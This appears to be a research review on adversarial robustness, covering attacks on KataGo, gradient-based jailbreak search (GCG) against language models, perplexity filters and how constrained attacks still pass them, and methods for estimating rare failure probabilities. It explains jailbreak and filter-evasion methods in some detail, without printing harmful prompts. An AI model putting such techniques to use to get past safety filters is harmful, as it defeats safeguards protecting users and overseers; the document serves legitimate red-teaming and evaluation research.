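Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the next attacker could win just by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but what the network learned from one didn't carry over well to the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu explained that the number of possible ring positions grows exponentially with the number of details that can vary, and that each adversary probably settles on one or two of them more or less arbitrarily.

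In the *gift attack*, which uses no ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu notes that similar shapes are fairly common in real games and are usually harmless, because the moves come in a different order and the rule doesn't apply. The network's predictions don't change when the rule does apply. So a failure that involves a familiar shape can still be very unlikely to happen by chance if it also depends on a rule that almost never matters.

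The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. It had used less than 5 percent as much computing as the program it attacked, so an attacker given more computing might do better. The attacker from the final round, with 26 percent as much computing, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

Another 2024 paper, *ResTNet*, combined transformer layers with convolutional ones and reported a large drop in a cyclic adversary's success rate, from 70.44 percent. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo also resisted old attackers but then lost to new ones, which is a reason to test such a network against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

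### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. Better play in ordinary games doesn't show that the networks can resist ring attacks, since the 2024 transformer also played at a top human level and still lost to them.

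The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the deciding game, which he won by avoiding fights and securing territory. In Pelrine's wins, KataGo had the head start, of nine stones, but it was an older version.

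In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. People who use it to review ordinary games will therefore rarely encounter the problem. Wu still considers it unsolved as a research question, because there are too many unusual combinations to cover with training examples, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

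### A victim that can be copied and doesn't change

One could object that KataGo was an unusually easy target. Its weights are public, so the team could run a private copy, play against it using the equivalent of six years of computing on one chip, and count on it to repeat its mistakes. Nobody can do that to a human professional, who would also remember losing to a ring of stones and avoid the next one.

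The private copy was important for finding the attack but much less important for using it. The bot that Pelrine beat on the public server belonged to someone unconnected with the team, and the wins against Leela Zero required no access to its network. Once someone had found the method on an open program, others could try it on closed ones.

The objection is stronger when the victim can change. The original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. An attacker without a private copy would have to practice in public, where the defender could see every game the program lost and train on it. The 97 percent win rate doesn't measure how well an attacker would do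 under those conditions.

Many AI systems stay fixed for months after release, and Wang and colleagues chose their setting to match this common case. When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers have more access than this adversary had, because they can also compute gradients.

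## Gradient-based jailbreak search compared with finding the likeliest failure

Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute how changes to a prompt would affect the reply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this to build Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic search for jailbreaks. GCG looks for the prompt that makes a chosen reply as probable as possible, regardless of how improbable that prompt is, so it isn't a search for the likeliest failure. A single formula covers both problems, and researchers have since tried several searches that fall between them.

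### Two minimization problems

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply $r$ gives $P(r \mid x)$, the chance that the model answers prompt $x$ with that reply. In GCG, the prompt consists of a harmful request, which stays fixed, and a suffix of extra tokens, which the search may change. The search tries to solve

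$$\min_{\text{suffix}} \; -\ln P(r \mid x),$$

where $r$ is the opening phrase of a compliant answer.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. GCG uses the gradient to predict which single-token replacements would help, computes the exact effect of a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

The likeliest failure is the solution of

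$$\min_{x \in F} \; -\ln p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the natural probability of the prompt and $F$ is the failure set. In this problem a prompt either fails or doesn't, and only its natural probability separates one failing prompt from another. GCG's formula doesn't contain $p(x)$ at all.

### One objective with a weight

A weight $\lambda$ joins the two:

$$J_\lambda(x) = -\ln P(r \mid x) - \lambda \ln p(x).$$

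Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the jailbreak attack. At $\lambda = 1$, the objective is the negative log-probability, in nats, that a user types $x$ and the model answers with $r$, so minimizing it finds the most likely way for that reply to occur. If $\lambda$ is very large, the search returns a common prompt that does no harm.

A prompt could also count as a failure when the reply's probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The likeliest failure is then the most probable prompt that meets this condition. Optimizing the weighted sum with a suitable $\lambda$ often finds that prompt, but when the choices are discrete, there may be no value of $\lambda$ that does.

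To see how much the weight matters, suppose an arbitrary 20-token string produces the target reply 90 percent of the time, and a fluent prompt of the same length does so only 1 percent of the time. If the natural distribution gives each token of the arbitrary string a probability of 1 in 50,000, the string has 10.8 nats per token, or about 216 nats in total. At an assumed 3 nats per token, the fluent prompt has only 60 nats, which makes it about $10^{68}$ times as probable as the arbitrary string.

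| | Fluent prompt | Arbitrary string |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the prompt | 60 nats | 216.4 nats |
| Improbability of the reply | 4.6 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Objective at $\lambda = 0$ | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Objective at $\lambda = 1$ | 64.6 | 216.5 |

The two prompts tie at a weight of about 0.03, so even a slight preference for natural text would reverse the choice. A small weight is enough because a reply that already has a probability of 1 percent can gain only a few nats of log probability, while prompts can differ by hundreds.

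Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, write the same trade-off for a whole distribution of suffixes. They maximize the average log probability of the reply, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference language model. With $\lambda$ as the size of the penalty and $p$ as the reference, the solution is the tilted distribution

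$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, P(r \mid x)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The most probable prompt under $q$ is the one that minimizes $J_\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, $q$ is the natural distribution conditioned on the reply, so samples from it are typical failures and its most probable prompt is the most likely failure. As $\lambda$ falls toward zero, $q$ concentrates on the prompts that the attack searches for. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) also treats prompt search as this kind of inference, and trains language models to propose varied solutions.

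### A search with both terms

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG with a penalty on improbable prompts. Their program keeps eight prompts at a time, each optimized for a different penalty weight. They point out that the program is the same as GCG when it keeps a single prompt and the weight is zero.

One experiment searched for 12-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open language model, favor "dog" as the next word, and rejected any prompt that already contained the word. The table shows some of the prompts it found. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the average number of nats per token, so an even choice among 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000.

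| Lead of "dog" over its closest rival (log odds) | Perplexity | Improbability of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | 51 nats |
| 0.97 | 91 | 54 nats |
| 3.24 | 208 | 64 nats |
| 3.59 | 341 | 70 nats |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | 106 nats |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | 118 nats |

If failure means that "dog" is the model's first choice, the most probable failure in the table has a surprisal of 54 nats and the strongest has 118. Raising the lead by about one nat, from 3.59 to 4.62, made the prompt 48 nats less probable. An attack with $\lambda = 0$ would always choose the larger lead, however improbable the prompt became. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for prompts with the same effect as a given one and found a similar trade-off, with more readable prompts reproducing the effect less closely.

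Including a likelihood term doesn't guarantee that a search finds the likeliest failure. Thompson and colleagues' search started from random tokens and didn't find the typing exercise about a quick brown fox, a far more natural lead-in to "dog" that most people could think of. That sentence is so common in training data that a language model gives nearly every word after the first few a probability close to 1. Adding a few ordinary words to reach 12 tokens would probably still leave its total surprisal well below 54 nats.

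The weights were also fairly light. Thompson and colleagues applied them to the average improbability per token, which is equivalent to using weights of about 0.008 to 0.83, all below 1, on the total for 12 tokens.

### Gradients and local minima

Both kinds of search can get stuck in local minima, as the search for the decoder's failures did. Thompson and colleagues report that this happened often with GCG and with their own method. They ran their search 60 times on one neuron in Pythia, changing only the random starting point. The strongest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts below 5 nats per token. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how good the best prompt is under either objective.

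A gradient also carries less information about a prompt than about an image, because it predicts the effect of a tiny change and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore has to compute the exact loss for its candidate replacements.

A likelihood term can make single replacements even harder. To change "in the morning" to "at the weekend" one word at a time, the search has to pass through phrases that nobody would write, and the likelihood term penalizes each one. *ContextBench* (2025) avoids this by keeping the tokens that contribute most to the effect and having a second language model rewrite the others together.

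A failed search is also weak evidence that no failure exists. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches over input tokens often find no trigger for a model's rarest outputs, even though those outputs do occur.

### Words can't get smaller

For the decoder and the image classifier, the likeliest failure came to dominate as the noise weakened. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* makes this limit precise by dividing a random deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ and letting $n$ grow. This scaling can't be applied directly to the words of a jailbreak prompt, because words can't be divided by a number.

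One could imitate the limit by raising each prompt's probability to the power $1/T$, rescaling, and letting $T$ fall toward zero. Common prompts would then become more probable relative to rare ones, and the likeliest failure would eventually account for most failures. But the distribution of real users' prompts has no such parameter to adjust, and no theorem guarantees that the likeliest failure accounts for most of the failures under it, or even a noticeable share.

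### Prompt length

For prompt length to replace the large number $N$ in large deviation theory, the probability of the whole failure set must shrink exponentially as tokens are added. It isn't enough that the probability of any particular prompt shrinks this way, because that is also true of harmless prompts.

Prompt length could serve as the large parameter if failure depended on an average over the whole prompt, such as the share of tokens that push the model toward compliance. The prompt would then behave like the hundred decisions. But if any prompt fails when it contains a particular sequence of three tokens, longer prompts fail more often, and length can't serve as the large parameter. If tokens are independent and uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000, the sequence has an improbability of 32.5 nats at any given position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 998 places for the sequence, which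 reduces the improbability of it appearing somewhere to about 25.6 nats.

Perplexity also differs from improbability because it is averaged over tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens at 3 nats each has a lower perplexity than one of 10 tokens at 5 nats each, but it totals 300 nats, compared with 50 for the shorter prompt. A search for the most fluent failure could return the long prompt, even though the short one may be far more likely to occur. Comparing them properly requires a natural distribution that includes prompt length.

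### Many wordings of one request

People can phrase the same idea in an enormous number of ways. Suppose a certain style of request causes a failure in any of $10^{15}$ wordings, each with an improbability of 60 nats. Together they have an improbability of only 25.5 nats. Another failing prompt, with an improbability of 55 nats and no close variants, would be the single likeliest failing prompt, but it would account for fewer than one failure in a trillion. Neither GCG nor a search for the single likeliest prompt takes into account how many equivalent wordings also fail.

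In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that optimized strings are unlikely to come from real users, so they search over categories of prompts instead, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. For each category, their program writes many realistic questions and measures how badly the model's answers break its rules of conduct on average. One model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a list.

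A category's average failure rate doesn't show how much traffic the category receives. A category that fails 90 percent of the time but contains one prompt in a billion causes fewer failures than one that fails 1 percent of the time and contains one prompt in a thousand. Ranking categories by how many failures they cause requires multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of traffic.

### A reply that stands in for harm

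The target reply in GCG is only the opening of a compliant answer. Zou and colleagues chose an opening because many harmful texts could answer a request, and because they wanted one suffix to work for many requests. They expected a model to keep complying once it had begun by agreeing.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found that Gemma-7B, a small Google model, often produced the target words and then refused. A prompt that gets this response can score almost perfectly on GCG's objective without causing any harm, but a harmful answer that opens differently doesn't improve the score.

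The test for success can also be inaccurate. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and rejects detailed harmful instructions if they mention that they are illegal. Automatic judges are better, but their accuracy varies. When two of Boreiko's team labeled 2,000 replies by hand, the best judge agreed with them 92 percent of the time, and another missed 52 percent of the harmful replies.

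A stand-in target, such as an agreeable opening, causes more trouble when the search also favors likely prompts. The most probable prompt that makes a chatbot begin by agreeing is presumably an ordinary request, perhaps for a recipe. GCG avoids this by fixing the harmful request and putting its content into the target phrase. The likelihood term then measures only how improbable the suffix is given the request. The probability that anyone would make the request has to be estimated separately.

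### Choosing a natural distribution

Prompts have no natural distribution as obvious as camera noise was for the image classifier. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) stress that a failure probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. They add that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures but doesn't track how probable they are.

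The choice of prompt distribution can reverse a comparison between models. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing. They compared two prompt distributions, one made mostly of rare characters from several scripts and the other of English text generated by a small language model.

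| Model | Rare characters | English text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.6% | at most 0.001% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems about 40 times less prone to the problem than GPT-5.4 under the first distribution, but the two are nearly equal under the second. Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS are close under the first distribution and differ by more than 10,000-fold under the second. The English text still reads as if a small language model wrote it, and the team doesn't present its figures as rates for real users.

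The same problem arises across languages. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from mostly English text that rejected 0.3 percent of 300 English requests. When they translated the requests, it rejected 69 percent of the Finnish versions and none of the Chinese ones. Because the underlying distribution makes ordinary Finnish look like an attack, it is a poor guide to which failures Finnish users will encounter.

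Even a perfect model of language would underestimate how often a jailbreak string appears in traffic once people can copy it from the internet. The string may have an improbability of 216 nats under any reasonable language model, but if one prompt in a million contains it, its improbability in the traffic is 13.8 nats. The users who paste it are trying to cause a failure, so their prompts don't belong to the natural distribution, but a company that estimates that distribution from recorded traffic will include them unless it removes them.

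### How improbable the found prompts are

Perplexity measurements agree that GCG's output is very far from ordinary text. Beetham and colleagues compared four ways of generating suffixes. Their average perplexities are easier to compare when converted to nats:

| Method | How it chooses a suffix | Average perplexity | Nats for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | maximizes the reply's probability | 94,619 | 229 |
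| AutoDAN | also favors readable text | 117 | 95 |
| AdvPrompter | trains a language model to write suffixes | 29 | 67 |
| LIAR | samples from a language model and keeps the best | 2.1 | 15 |

At 11.5 nats per token, GCG's suffixes are slightly less predictable than tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. A few extreme strings can dominate an average perplexity, so the figure for a typical suffix may be lower. Thompson and colleagues measured 3.7 nats per token in 12-token excerpts of ordinary text. In Beetham and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded more often on a single attempt than the methods that produced more natural text.

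Al-Lawati and colleagues measured perplexity per character rather than per token. Some models split a rare character into several tokens, and the rest are easy to predict once the first is known, so perplexity per token makes strange text look more ordinary than it is.

If GCG finds a failing suffix with a surprisal of 229 nats, the likeliest failing suffix of that length has a surprisal of at most 229 nats. This bound is very loose if people could type something with a surprisal of 60 nats that causes the same failure.

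*Perplexity filters* defend against jailbreaks by rejecting improbable prompts. Boreiko and colleagues built one by counting how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text, and set its threshold so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text would pass. The filter reduced the success rate of the original GCG attack to effectively zero.

They then restricted each attack's search to prompts that would pass the filter, so natural probability limited which prompts an attack could use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a similar link for attacks on a network's internal activity, where searching within a fixed distance amounts to picking the most effective option whose natural probability is above a set level.

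Under this limit, GCG's average success rate over ten models fell only from 28 to 24 percent. PRS, a random search that doesn't use gradients, fell from 89 to 82 percent. GCG's original output was therefore unnatural mostly because nothing in the objective discouraged it. Many of the same requests also had successful prompts within the limit.

The threshold was lenient, though, at about 10.5 nats per token, and the filter scored only pairs of neighboring tokens, so text could pass and still make no sense. With this filter, the random search succeeded about 62 percent of the time on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter until it rejected 5 percent of ordinary text, the search struggled to exceed 25 percent on the same requests.

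The team also tried a stricter filter for naturalness, which used Llama's own probabilities. The random search again succeeded 62 percent of the time, but it needed about seven times as much computing as with no filter. The pair-counting filter had increased the computing needed by only half.

Some attacks have no improbable text for a filter to detect. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 fluent attacks that relied on meaning rather than odd strings. The filter flagged none of them at any of the five thresholds, and 346 succeeded.

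Other attacks add a fluent optimized suffix to an ordinary request, so averaging over the whole prompt can hide the point where the text changes. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests a detector that looks for that point instead.

Fluent prompts found by a search can still differ from what people write. Al-Lawati and colleagues set a filter to reject 1 percent of 735 real user prompts. It rejected every failing prompt made of rare characters and 68 percent of those in English. Their English prompts are still much closer to real use than GCG's strings are.

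### Red-teaming with a likelihood term

Adding a likelihood term to an attack doesn't always weaken it. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) trained six-token prompts to make a Google model produce unsafe replies. A classifier scored each reply, and they backpropagated the score through the model to adjust the prompt. One version added a *realism loss*, which penalizes tokens to which a language model assigns low probability.

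A larger classifier that the search had not used then scored only the replies to 200 prompts from each version. By this measure, 12 percent of the prompts from the plain search had worked, compared with 62 percent with the realism loss. The classifier used in training had put the plain search at 71 percent. Many of those prompts had apparently exploited errors in that classifier without making the model misbehave.

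In the training setup, the classifier saw both the prompt and the reply, so an offensive prompt could make a harmless reply look unsafe. When the team hid the prompt from the classifier and left out the realism loss, success was 57 percent. The realism loss probably helped for a similar reason, by keeping the search close to text the classifier could judge correctly. If so, the result fits the trade-off Thompson and colleagues measured. They found that natural prompts were weaker when the score measured the intended effect directly, but such prompts can work better when the score is easy to fool.

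This method doesn't search for the most likely failure either, because the team chose the strength of the realism loss to get good results and had no reason to pick the value that would make the objective match a natural probability.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, come closer. They train a language model to write prompts, using a *GFlowNet*, a method that learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few prompts with the highest reward. The reward here is

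$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,E[\ln p_{\text{toxic}}]\Big) \cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $p_{\text{toxic}}$ is a classifier's probability that a reply is toxic, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the prompt's probability under a reference language model, and the average is over the target model's replies. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly each part counts, and their ratio $\beta/\gamma$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

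With both constants equal to 1, the reward is close to the probability that the prompt occurs and gets a toxic reply. A GFlowNet that learned this reward perfectly would therefore generate typical failures in nearly their natural proportions. Each wording of a request would appear separately in the output, so having many wordings would increase a request's total share.

Balancing the two parts proved difficult. Lee and colleagues list three prompts that all scored almost perfectly for toxicity, with log scores between −0.06 and −0.01:

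| Length of the prompt | Log score for toxicity | Log score for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 17 words | −0.06 | −83.1 |
| 16 words | −0.01 | −87.5 |
| 10 words | −0.04 | −26.0 |

All three prompts are grammatical English, but a GFlowNet that followed this reward exactly would produce the shortest more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others. Length explains only part of the difference, because the short prompt also scores better per word. The model would exploit errors in the classifier if toxicity had much more weight in the reward, and would write harmless prompts if likelihood did.

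To solve this, the team added a second stage of training. They collected the prompts that passed a minimum on both scores, then trained a fresh copy of the language model on them, weighting each prompt equally. This made the attacks more diverse and more effective, and models trained to refuse them also resisted other attacks based on reinforcement learning. But equal weighting discards the prompts' natural proportions, so how often the final model writes a prompt no longer indicates how often that prompt would occur by chance.

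### An experiment that would decide the question

GCG and the search for the likeliest failure have different aims, as their formulas show, but the evidence is mixed on how much their results differ in practice. GCG's prompts are extremely improbable, and Thompson and colleagues had to give up fluency to get stronger effects. But Al-Lawati and colleagues found that English prompts that caused very long replies were more natural than average for four of the six models they checked. Perhaps models respond more reliably to familiar text, in which case even a search that ignores likelihood might tend to find such text.

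To compare gradient-based jailbreak search with finding the likeliest failure, researchers would need a case small enough to solve completely. If prompts had three positions and each could hold any of 1,000 tokens, there would be a billion prompts, and researchers could run a small language model on every one. If they fixed the natural distribution of prompts beforehand, they could find the exact likeliest failure, the total probability of failure and the full range of typical failures.

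The next step would be to run GCG from many random starting points, using the same prompts and the same definition of failure. The main result would be how much less likely, in nats, the prompts it finds are than the likeliest failure. The baseline would be the same gap for failing prompts picked at random. If GCG came no closer than the random picks, its gradient would carry no useful information about likelihood. Repeating the search with different values of $\lambda$, including 1, would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the search getting stuck.

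Researchers would then have to test longer prompts, since a result for three tokens might not hold for 20. They could no longer test every prompt, but they could compare the searches' results with failures from a very large random sample. If the gap per token stayed the same as prompts grew longer, GCG's results would become exponentially less probable relative to the most likely failure.

ARC has already built much of what is needed to find the likeliest failure. It measured the true probabilities of rare outputs, down to one in a billion, in language models of one, two and four layers. It draws prompts from distributions with independent tokens, so the exact probability of every prompt is known. ARC has also adapted GCG's search into a sampler that takes the prompt's probability into account. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes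 the study of rare events in these models as "still in its infancy".

Developers would also want to know which failures are more useful to fix. Researchers could train one copy of the model on GCG's prompts and another on the likeliest failures, then measure how much each copy's natural failure rate fell and how much harder it became to attack. Each copy might improve mainly on one measure, as happened with the image classifiers trained on noise or on attacks.

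## Estimating how often a language model fails by chance

Counting failures is a poor way to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate, because a tester has to run the model billions of times to see even a few. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities from about 65,000 runs. The small models in this ARC study would suit an exact comparison between jailbreak search and the most likely failure.

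Whether a language model fails depends partly on which prompt a user sends and partly on the random choices the model makes when picking its words. Wu and Hilton always took the model's highest-scoring token, so in their experiments the prompt alone determined whether the model failed. Most of the 2026 research instead studies randomly sampled answers to a fixed prompt.

### A rare word after a random prompt

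Wu and Hilton used eight natural distributions of prompts, each 21 to 34 tokens long. Each token is drawn independently from a list, such as English words, Spanish words, hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code. They counted the model as failing when its next token was a chosen target. The target is harmless, but it is a good stand-in for a real failure because anyone with enough computing power can measure its true probability.

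To get those true probabilities, they ran models with one, two and four layers on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then kept up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could make roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) calls to the model. In that many calls, plain sampling would produce a one-in-100,000 output 0.66 times on average and a one-in-a-billion output 0.00007 times.

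Two of their four estimators use importance sampling, so they have to find prompts that produce the target. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) tilts each position in the prompt separately:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the natural distribution of the token at position $i$, and $s_i(x_i)$ is the average gradient, which estimates how much the token $x_i$ would raise the target's score. The constant $T$ sets the strength of the tilt. Because ITGIS treats positions as independent, it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of tokens, such as a target that scores highest only when the last two tokens match.

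The other two estimators extrapolate from the network's internal values on ordinary prompts, without searching for prompts that cause failures. The simpler one, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, measures how far the target's score falls below the winning score on each prompt, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond zero.

### Turning a jailbreak search into a sampler

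*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) can handle combinations of tokens. It samples whole prompts from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token $t$. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time.

The walk's proposals come from GCG, the gradient-based jailbreak search. At each step the sampler picks a random position and uses the gradient to predict how much each possible replacement token would raise the target's score. GCG keeps the best replacement it tests, but the sampler draws one with probability proportional to $p_i(x_i')\,e^{g/T}$, where $g$ is the predicted gain. A naturally rare token therefore needs a larger predicted gain to be as likely to be drawn as a common one.

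An acceptance test then corrects for the gradient's mistakes. If $\phi(x'|x)$ is the chance of proposing prompt $x'$ from prompt $x$, the walk moves to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

$$r = \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\; e^{(M_t(x')-M_t(x))/T}\; \frac{\phi(x|x')}{\phi(x'|x)}.$$

Because the test uses exact scores and exact natural probabilities, the walk visits prompts in proportion to $q$ in the long run, however inaccurate the gradient's predictions are. Inaccurate predictions only slow the walk, but they can slow it so much that it never reaches a failure within the budget.

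The last step is to turn the visited prompts into a probability:

$$P(\text{failure}) = E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ produces } t\}\right].$$

With $T=1$, the ratio of sampling probability to natural probability is 148 times as high for a prompt that scores 5 points higher than another. Each sample of the higher-scoring prompt counts 1/148 as much in the average.

This sampler uses $p(x)$ in the proposals, the acceptance test and the weights, while the unweighted attack ignores it. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be turned into an estimator in the same way, as long as someone can compute the ratio $p/q$. That rules out human red-teamers, since nobody can say how likely a person was to think of a particular prompt.

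### The likeliest activation

The fourth estimator, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), uses the most likely failure inside the network. The model condenses the prompt into an activation vector of 512 numbers just before it scores its vocabulary. QLD records this vector for 65,536 ordinary prompts and *whitens* the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, with no correlation between perpendicular directions.

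If the whitened vectors were Gaussian, the most probable vector that yields the target would be the shortest one, as it was for the decoder's noise.

The search is also easier than it was for the decoder or the image classifier. The target token must score higher than each of the 48,261 others, and each of these conditions holds on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The region where they all hold is therefore convex, so it has one nearest point and no other local minimum where the search could get stuck.

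Wu and Hilton use only the direction of this shortest vector. They split each recorded activation into the part along that direction and the remainder, and treat the two as independent. They can then combine any first part with any remainder, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Their estimate is the share of these that yields the target.

How much this method helps depends on whether both parts contribute to the failure. In a Gaussian example where they contribute equally, estimating the probability $p$ of an event takes about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If the failure depends on one part alone, the method takes about a billion samples, the same as plain sampling.

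Whitening removes correlation, but it doesn't make the parts independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving while it was still worse than importance sampling. The remaining error must come mostly from assuming independence.

### Two rankings

Wu and Hilton found in 2024 that the importance samplers were more accurate than the other methods. They scored each estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for MHIS, 1.92 for ITGIS, 2.16 for QLD and 2.48 for the bell curve, compared with 2.62 for always guessing the best constant. ITGIS had a lower loss than MHIS on the one-layer model, probably because tokens interact less in a smaller network.

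This ranking is now mainly of historical interest because of how the study handled zeros. An importance sampler that finds no failing prompt returns an estimate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore converted every raw estimate $x$ to $ax^c + b$, choosing the three constants to fit the known true probabilities. This replaced each zero with the positive number $b$, but the constants can't be fitted this way when the true probabilities are unknown.

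In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the conversion, using a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed an error in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse than it was. The importance samplers fell to last place because they often found nothing for the rarest targets.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced *GA-AMLS*, which works with activations and approaches the failure in stages. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts, discards the 60 percent in which the target is furthest from being the model's output, and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then changes the activations at random, rejecting any change that puts an activation back below the cutoff. The process repeats until the target is the model's output. Each round multiplies the probability estimate by about 0.4, so a one-in-a-billion event takes around 23 rounds.

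For each method, the table gives the factor by which overestimating every probability would produce the same average loss. This version of the loss penalizes overestimating and underestimating by a given factor about equally.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 110 | 750 | 250 |
| QLD | 1,300 | 830 | 650 |
| ITGIS | 13,000 | 50,000 | 130,000 |
| MHIS | 53,000 | 52,000 | 37,000 |

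A few very bad estimates dominate averages like these, so a typical estimate was more accurate than the table suggests. Still, errors of this size could make a one-in-a-billion risk look like a one-in-a-million risk.

The better method also depends on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates more heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS on all three models, because its errors tend to be overestimates. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that kind of error. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target.

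Some of the measured error comes from uncertainty in the "true" probabilities used for comparison. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four cases, so the "true" value is uncertain by roughly 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu dropped targets with fewer than 20 cases, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently, although it still did better on the rarest of the remaining targets.

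GA-AMLS also needs a formula for how common extreme activations are. In tests on hexadecimal prompts, its estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 11 of 12 targets with a Gaussian formula, and for one of the 12 with a heavy-tailed formula. In both activation methods, an extreme activation may not correspond to any text a user could type.

### Failures that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton still favor estimating from activations, and a thought experiment shows why. SHA-256 is a *hash function*, which scrambles any text into 256 bits. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt and fails if the output is one particular hash. Finding a prompt that produces this hash would take about $2^{256}$, or $10^{77}$, tries, and a gradient wouldn't help the search. An importance sampler would therefore return zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random,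 which gives $2^{-256}$, or 177 nats of improbability.

So a failure's probability can be easy to estimate even when the failure is infeasible to find. The estimate is only an expectation, though. If users sent only a million different prompts, all equally often, the true probability of that hash would be either zero or at least one in a million. The estimate of $2^{-256}$ means that zero is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain.

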